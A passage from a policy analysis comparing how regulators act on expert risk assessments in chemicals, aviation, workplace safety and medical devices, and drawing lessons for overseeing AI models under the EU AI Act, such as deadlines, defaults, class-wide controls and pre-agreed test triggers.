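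The AI Act's deadline is shorter than the one in REACH, but it covers only the decision on whether to begin, while the REACH deadline covers a draft of the control. The Commission has often missed the REACH deadline by many months. An alert is in some ways more like the conclusion of a REACH substance evaluation, which authorities often did not follow up. A two-week deadline in those cases would at least have required someone to decide whether to begin.

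### How much discretion should the Office have?

One argument for discretion is that the panel needs only a suspicion to issue an alert and does not have to consider the burden an investigation would place on the Office or the provider. If every alert led to a full evaluation, the panel's 31 scientists could decide how the Office spent much of its time, and a mistaken alert would take staff away from a more dangerous model.

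EU law also requires the Commission's measures to be proportionate, which means they must serve their purpose, burden companies no more than necessary and have benefits that justify the burden. In *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* (2026), Mougan, Morlock and colleagues apply this requirement to tests of whether a model can find and exploit unknown software flaws. Several of them work at the AI Office but wrote in a personal capacity.

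Mougan and colleagues compare three tests. HonestCyberEval is cheap and shows the model which code contains the flaw. A model that fails even with this help is unlikely to succeed in a real attack, but a pass is only weak evidence that it would succeed. BountyBench is more realistic but harder to set up. CyberGym covers more flaws and gives the most reliable results, but appears to be the most expensive. A regulator could start with the cheap test and use the others only if the model passes or there are other signs of danger. Mougan and colleagues conclude that the right balance depends on the model and its use, and that finding it requires judgment. A law that prescribed the same response to every alert would leave no room for that judgment.

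The case for binding the Office rests mainly on its limited resources. According to Christoph, the unit that oversees models with systemic risk is small, and the organisation Pour Demain recommended expanding the staff who supervise general-purpose models to at least 160 by 2030. An understaffed office has a reason to close difficult alerts or settle for informal promises. Christoph warns that if early discussions produce only vague assurances, providers will conclude that the Office wants to avoid confrontation.

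The Commission's record with large online platforms suggests that it will open AI cases quickly but take a long time to finish them. It gained similar powers over those platforms in August 2023 and opened a case against X, formerly Twitter, within months. But none of its early cases led to a fine in the first year, and an AI provider may replace its model several times in that much time.

Requiring the Office to publish its reasons for closing an alert would partly address this concern and add little work, since the Office has to evaluate the alert anyway. It could still refuse to act, as the FAA can refuse the NTSB's recommendations, but outsiders could judge whether the refusal was sensible. The main objection is that an explanation might reveal a provider's trade secrets or a weakness that attackers could use. The Office could address this by publishing a summary at first and the rest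 once the provider had fixed the problem.

A deadline for completing investigations would be harder to justify. Testers may need weeks to examine one model thoroughly, and a rushed evaluation could miss the danger or not hold up in court. The delays under REACH show that the Commission can miss a legal deadline by years, so a new deadline would need a consequence for missing it.

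## Why some recommendations are carried out and others are not

The nine cases differ in who decides, what the law demands of the decision-maker, and what happens until it acts.

| Case | Assessor | Decision-maker | Duty to respond | Deadline | Default | Product change | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australian chemicals | Federal scheme | States, and since 2021 a federal minister | None | None | Use continues | Slow | Not acted on |
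| EU chemicals (authorisation) | Two expert committees | Commission with member states | Must decide each application | 3 months for a draft | Use continues for those who applied on time | Slow | Delayed |
| US workplaces | NIOSH | OSHA | None | None in general | Old limit stays | Slow | Delayed |
| US air safety | NTSB | FAA and others | Yes, for the Transportation Department | 90 days to reply, none to act | Aircraft keep flying | Slow | Some refusals |
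| New drugs in the EU | EU drugs agency | Commission | No duty to ban | None for the Commission's decision | Sale continues unless national law forbids it | Months | Overtaken by substitutes |
| US medical software | FDA reviewers | FDA | No separate assessor | 151 days in practice (2024 median) | No sale until authorised | Months | Hard for outsiders to see |
| US AI testing centre | The centre | White House and Commerce Department | None | None | Release allowed | Months | Controls with no known recommendation |
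| AI companies | External evaluators | The developer | None | None | Release allowed | Months | Fixes often unverified |
| EU AI Act | Scientific panel | Commission's AI Office | Must decide, need not explain | 2 weeks to decide whether to act | Sale continues | Months | No known alert yet |

Several of these features vary together across the nine cases, so the cases cannot show how much each one matters. But a single case can show that a proposed cause is not enough by itself to make advice fail, or that advice can fail without it.

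### Duty to respond

Neither the Australian states nor OSHA had to respond to their assessors' recommendations, and both left advice unused for years. PwC's *Consultation Regulation Impact Statement* (2013), written for Australia's environment ministers, attributes the low uptake of recommendations partly to the lack of a formal legal link between a recommendation and state action.

Aviation counts against this explanation. The FAA had a duty to respond and still refused to require traffic displays. Recipients outside the Transportation Department, most of which have no such duty, had a better record in 2025 than the department's own agencies. The FDA followed 88% of its advisers' votes, though they are not binding. A duty to respond is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for adoption. When an agency refuses, however, the duty produces a dated record of its reasons, which lawmakers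 and courts can use later.

### Defaults that favour continued use

The default, meaning what is allowed until the regulator decides, is a better predictor of delay. A device company has to wait for FDA's decision, so it presses for one. Employers had no similar reason to hurry OSHA while the old silica limit stayed in force. Companies that apply on time under REACH also have little reason to hurry, because they can keep using the substance until a decision is made.

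Recommendations can be carried out even when the default is that a product stays in use until a decision is made. Aircraft keep flying while the FAA considers a recommendation, yet recipients have implemented 82% of the NTSB's closed recommendations. The FDA took the advised safety measure in 23 of 26 cases, although those drugs were already on sale. The US government restricted Claude Fable 5 three days after its release, although anyone could use it by default. The default seems to affect how long a decision takes more than its outcome.

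### The burden of proof

OSHA's heavy burden of proof helps explain its delays, but MSHA, the mine regulator, adopted the same silica limit even later despite facing an easier test in court.

In the EU the burden is on the company that wants permission, but the Commission still took 14.5 months on average to draft a decision. One reason is that it didn't always hold companies to that burden. It told the European Ombudsman that it had sometimes asked applicants for more information and then waited for the committees to write supplementary opinions. Yet the Commission had argued in one of its decisions that accepting late information would amount to "an abuse of process", because the chemical would stay in use for longer.

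A heavy burden of proof hinders class-wide controls most. The court that struck down OSHA's 1989 rule required separate evidence for each of hundreds of substances, which eliminated most of the time saved by regulating them together.

### Many approvals

In *Implementation* (1973), Jeffrey Pressman and Aaron Wildavsky studied a federal jobs programme in Oakland, California, that produced few jobs even though almost everyone involved supported its aims. Their explanation was that a programme needing many approvals can fail even if nobody opposes it. If a programme needs 30 independent approvals and each has a 95% chance of success, the chance that all 30 succeed is 0.95³⁰, or about 21%.

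The programme's calculated chance of success depends heavily on the probability assumed for each approval. At 99% the programme succeeds 74% of the time, and at 90% only 4%. *Improbable Implementation* (Alexander, 1989) found no empirical basis for the probabilities and concluded that the model fits only one special case of how governments carry out policy.

Elinor Bowen replied to Pressman and Wildavsky in 1982 by relaxing their assumptions. Advocates can go back to an official who refused, bundle several approvals into one package, use early approvals to win later ones, or drop the most contested parts. If each attempt has a 95% chance and advocates can try a second time after a refusal, they win each approval 99.75% of the time and all 30 approvals 93% of the time. If they instead bundle the 30 approvals into ten packages, each with a 95% chance, the programme succeeds 60% of the time.

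That figure for bundling is optimistic, because a package can attract the opponents of everything in it. OSHA's 1989 rule covered 428 air contaminants, and the whole rule was struck down. Repeated attempts also take time. On average 1.5 of the 30 approvals fail at the first attempt, so if each new attempt takes a year, the programme finishes about 18 months later. Silica dust was as dangerous in 2016 as in 1974, so advocates could keep trying, but a recommendation about one version of an AI model may be out of date by the second attempt.

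Advice can be followed even when it has to pass through several bodies. Under REACH, a committee opinion goes through two Commission departments and a vote of the member states. Yet *Data Requirements for Implementing the “Essential-Use” Concept in Chemical Legislation* (Figuière, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found that the Commission followed its socio-economic committee in 281 of 331 authorisation cases (85%). The long process mostly caused delay. In 2018 the Commission introduced internal arrangements to meet its three-month limit, but told the Ombudsman that they had worked only for uncontroversial files. In American aviation, the FAA itself refused the traffic displays, so a shorter process would not have helped.

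Australia's states act in parallel, so the model of a chain does not fit. A state that does nothing leaves its own rivers unprotected but doesn't stop the others from acting. If each of eight jurisdictions independently has a 95% chance of adopting a control, all eight adopt it only 66% of the time, but on average 95% of them do.

The 2021 register is a form of bundling because a state can apply every later listing through one law, but that law can take years to enact. In November 2025 EnviX reported that Western Australia had a draft but no date for enacting it, South Australia had announced only that it intended to write a policy, and the Northern Territory had published nothing official.

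### Thin capacity and vague advice

PwC expected environment agencies in each of Australia's eight jurisdictions to face decisions on perhaps 80 new and existing chemicals a year, or 640 decisions in total. In the EU, the Commission told the Ombudsman that neither it nor ECHA had the capacity to handle the applications they received.

Limited capacity explains backlogs well but hardly explains refusals. More staff would allow more decisions, but an agency can assign them to the wrong work, as OSHA did with the injury rule that Congress cancelled. Small assessors can also be quick. The US testing centre, for example, helped to assess a Chinese model within a week of its release.

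Vague wording adds to the work of carrying out a recommendation, as it did for the Australian states, but exact wording does not ensure prompt action. NIOSH gave OSHA an exact number for silica, and the NTSB named the equipment it wanted in aircraft, yet both waited many years. An exact recommendation makes a refusal easier to identify and saves work for a decision-maker that already wants to act.

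### Political and industry pressure

*Preferred Policies When There is a Concern for Probability of Adoption* (Zeckhauser, 1981) treats a policy's chance of adoption as depending on who gains, who loses and by how much. Zeckhauser assessed ten American environmental laws for methods of spreading the gains and losses, including coupling a measure with other legislation and phasing it in. OSHA phased in dust controls for hydraulic fracturing companies by giving them until 2021 to install them, three years longer than it gave most employers. Phasing in a rule can win over opponents, but it prolongs exposure for the people the rule is meant to protect.

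The Stockholm Convention, the treaty on long-lasting pollutants, is not one of the nine cases, so it can be used to check them. Its review committee of experts recommends whether to ban or restrict a chemical and which uses to exempt, and the treaty's members then decide. Figuière and colleagues compared the recommendations with the decisions up to November 2023. They found that the committee recommended 48 exemptions for 13 of the 22 chemicals or groups that members had added to the original list, and none for the other nine.

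The treaty's members granted more exemptions than the committee recommended. The committee had advised against exempting PFOA in photographic coatings and in membranes for medical textiles and water treatment, because companies were already phasing it out of those uses. Members exempted these uses anyway for a limited time, after some governments insisted that their domestic manufacturers had no alternative. Members also exempted three uses that the committee had never assessed. The study does not count how often members departed from the committee's advice, so it gives no adoption rate for the treaty.

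The committee had already considered costs and alternatives, so members can't defend these exemptions by saying that their advisers ignored economics. The members may have had newer information from manufacturers, but a committee could have checked it before they voted.

The same study found that the EU followed its advisers much more closely. On exemptions from restrictions, the Commission followed its socio-economic committee in 110 cases and departed from it in six. The study describes 47 of the 50 departures on authorisations. In 45 of those 47, the Commission was stricter than its advisers, granting permission for a shorter time or for only part of the use.

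A likely reason for this difference is that some decision-makers must justify departing from scientific advice more fully than others. EU courts require the Commission to have evidence of equal weight before it departs from an opinion, while the Stockholm Convention sets no criteria for exemptions. Industry pressure alone can't explain the difference, because chemical companies also lobby in Brussels. But legal requirements may not fully explain it either, because FDA usually follows its advisory committees' votes without any such rule.

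Pressure against a rule can fail, and pressure can also lead to new restrictions. OSHA's silica rule survived a lawsuit from employers. In June 2026, people close to the president obtained restrictions on a leading AI company, though no assessor is known to have recommended them.

### Delay and the life of a product

If a company sells one version of a product for L months, and the decision-maker needs D months after that version's release to impose a control on it, the control applies for L − D months, or (L − D)/L of the time the version is on sale. If D is greater than L, the share is zero.

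The Commission's 14.5 months can be used for D, although it understates the delay because it covers only the draft decision. A chemical on sale for ten years (L = 120) would be under control for 105.5 months, or 88% of the time. An AI model that its developer replaces after five months would never be under control. The table gives the share for other combinations.

| Time to decide (D) | Sold for 120 months | Sold for 24 months | Sold for 12 months | Sold for 5 months |
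|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14.5 months | 88% | 40% | 0% | 0% |
| 3 months | 98% | 88% | 75% | 40% |
| 2 weeks | Over 99% | 98% | 96% | 90% |

Cutting the decision time from 14.5 months to three increases the share of the product's life that the decision covers by 10 percentage points for the chemical with a ten-year life and by 40 for the AI model with a five-month life. To cover half of the model's life, the decision would have to come within two and a half months. That is shorter than the legal limit under REACH, and the Commission has called that limit unrealistic.

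The formula gives every month equal weight, regardless of how much harm happens in it. If most customers use a new model in its first weeks, a late control protects fewer people than one would expect from the percentage. If the developer lets people download the model, a later control cannot recall their copies. The next version may also remove the danger without an order from a regulator.

The calculation assumes that the product is on sale while officials decide. Under FDA's default, the product can't be sold until they have decided, so the control applies for every month of sale, and delay hurts the company and patients who would have benefited from the product.

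### Class-wide controls and triggers agreed in advance

With a class-wide control, regulators don't need a new decision for each version. Suppose a developer releases 12 versions in five years, one every five months. If regulators took 14.5 months to decide on each version, every version would be replaced before its decision was made. A single control on the whole series, adopted after 14.5 months, would apply for the remaining 45.5 of the 60 months, or 76%. Even if it took twice as long because regulators had to collect evidence for the whole class, it would still cover 52% of the period.

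A class-wide control may restrict harmless products. In the example, nine versions appear after the control takes effect, and if a third of them are safe, the developer faces restrictions on three versions for no benefit. The control may also miss dangerous products outside its definition, as happened when newer opioids came from chemical families unrelated to fentanyl. If half of the later products fell outside the class, coverage would drop from 76% to 38%.

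Exemptions can correct the first error. According to H2 Compliance (2025), a consultancy, Australia plans to regulate groups of chemicals together to avoid harmful substitutes. Australia's broad ban on mercury compounds exempts some essential uses. But each exemption needs a separate decision, and exemptions can multiply, as they have under the Stockholm Convention.

Figuière and colleagues examine a stricter rule from the Montreal Protocol, the treaty on chemicals that damage the ozone layer. Since 1992, the treaty has counted a use as essential only if it is necessary for health, safety or the functioning of society and has no acceptable alternative. They judge that the rule might have affected up to 35 of the 48 exemptions recommended under the Stockholm Convention. The rule alone would not stop members from exempting uses that the committee had never assessed.

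A decision-maker can also agree in advance that a certain test result will lead to a certain control. Most of the argument then takes place before the product exists, and D shrinks to the time needed to run the test and confirm the result. If that takes two weeks after release, the control covers 90% of the life of a version that lasts five months, and it can cover the version's whole life if the developer tests before release.

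The Department of the Environment also expected Australia's predefined controls to let companies predict how a chemical would be controlled before they submitted it for assessment, so that they might choose a less harmful chemical. FDA's change plans similarly define permissions in advance.

Triggers lose precision because someone has to choose them before the danger is well understood. Suppose 10 of 100 model versions are dangerous, and a test flags 90% of the dangerous versions and 10% of the safe ones. It flags nine of each, so half of the resulting controls are mistakes. A second, more thorough test would remove many of the false alarms but add weeks to D.

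The choice of measurement also matters. The AI Act's threshold of 10²⁵ training operations is fairly easy to check but is a weak indicator of what a model can do. Anthropic's threshold for AI-driven research is more closely tied to the danger, but METR's estimate was too uncertain to show whether the company had crossed it. Developers can also change thresholds they set themselves.

### Which lessons transfer to AI

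The easiest practice to apply to AI is replying publicly to recommendations, with reasons. It works for any product and doesn't require agreement on how dangerous a model is. Aviation's 90-day timetable would be too slow, since a model version that lasts five months would be about 60% through its life, but a developer could reply within two weeks. It could publish a summary at once and hold back details that would help attackers until it had fixed the problem. Evidence from aviation suggests that this would make developers only modestly more likely to carry out recommendations, but replying takes little effort.

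Assessors should also check the fix themselves, as the NTSB does before it closes a file. This takes staff time and requires the developer to give assessors access again, which it can currently refuse to do.

Compliance may be easier to secure for AI than for chemicals. A REACH authorisation can bind thousands of workplaces, and inspectors found that about one in six downstream users were breaking the additional conditions. A developer that runs a model on its own computers can change a safeguard for every customer at once. It cannot do this for models that people have downloaded, so controls on those models have to come before release.

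FDA's default of requiring permission before sale would only partly suit AI models. A device company can show that its software detects one condition accurately enough, but the UK's AI Security Institute considered the science too immature to certify a general model as safe. If every model needed permission, officials would have to approve or refuse many of them without a clear standard. A narrower rule could delay a release only until the developer had completed agreed tests for particular dangers, such as help with biological weapons. Three weeks of testing would equal about 14% of the life of a version that lasts five months, and would delay safe models too.

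OSHA's way of building a case is the least suited to AI. An agency can spend years collecting evidence on one exposure limit and still protect workers at the end, but an AI model studied for that long would be gone by then. Yet the restrictions on Fable show the danger of requiring no proof at all, because outsiders still cannot judge the grounds for them.

A temporary order would be a reasonable compromise. The government could restrict a model at once, but the order would lapse after a few weeks unless the assessor published evidence to support it. Britain's temporary drug bans and the emergency standards of the American regulator OSHA are precedents, but courts suspended or struck down all or part of five of the nine emergency standards that OSHA issued between 1971 and 1983. A law for AI would have to specify how much evidence is needed to issue an order, or courts might require too much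 for an emergency.

Advance commitments suit AI particularly well because developers already test their models before release. *Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) recommends that, before an audit begins, developers define what they will do at each level of a test result. It also advises regulators to connect audit results to enforcement. Otherwise, a developer could still ignore its own commitments.

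Stein and colleagues compared nine auditing regimes, almost all American, in industries such as aviation, finance and telecommunications. Public bodies were more involved where information was sensitive, claims were expensive to verify, risks were uncertain and outsiders could suffer serious harm. Because advanced AI has all four features, the researchers want public bodies to run the most safety-critical tests, particularly those that require access to a model's inner workings, and private auditors to do more of the work on company governance and security.

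The study roughly estimates that public bodies in a large jurisdiction might need hundreds of employees to do this, far more than the US testing centre's budget could pay for. It compares who audits and under what conditions, but does not measure which arrangement prevents more harm, so it supports the proposed division of work only indirectly.

### Would merging assessor and decision-maker help?

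Merging the risk assessor and the regulator would remove a handover and some duplicated work, but the saving may be modest, and merged agencies have a mixed record. EPA was slow to act on TCE, while FDA is usually quick with AI devices. The default, meaning what happens if the agency does not act, explains this difference better than the agencies' structure does. The Red Book committee looked at other agencies and found no structure that was clearly better.

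The Productivity Commission recommended that Australia separate regulatory roles further. Ministers would make policy, a federal agency with statutory independence would assess chemicals, expert bodies would set standards, and the states would generally enforce them. Australia had no expert body to set environmental standards, and combining assessment with state enforcement would not have created one. It might also have left eight small agencies repeating the same scientific work.

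Merging risk assessment with regulation also hides disagreement, as when a company withdraws a change plan after FDA's reviewers object. The public can see the FAA's refusal of the NTSB's advice on traffic displays only because the two agencies are separate and the NTSB keeps a record.

The case against merging risk assessors with decision-makers is even stronger for AI companies, because the developer already decides whether to release a system. Making evaluators employees would give them better access, but the company would then control their careers and findings. METR's staff work inside Anthropic but can publish their risk analyses without its consent. This arrangement provides much of the benefit of working closely together without a merger, though Anthropic can end it.

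Governments could make the regulator and the risk assessor depend on each other without combining them. Alexander suggests that successful implementation may need this kind of interdependence. For example, a law could let a regulator keep a temporary restriction in place only if a separate assessor had published a finding of serious risk, and require the regulator to answer every such finding within two weeks. Because the assessor's findings would then have consequences, the assessor would also come under the pressure that now falls on the regulator. Its leaders would need fixed terms and its budget would need protection. Otherwise, a government could get the findings it wanted by replacing the people who write them.
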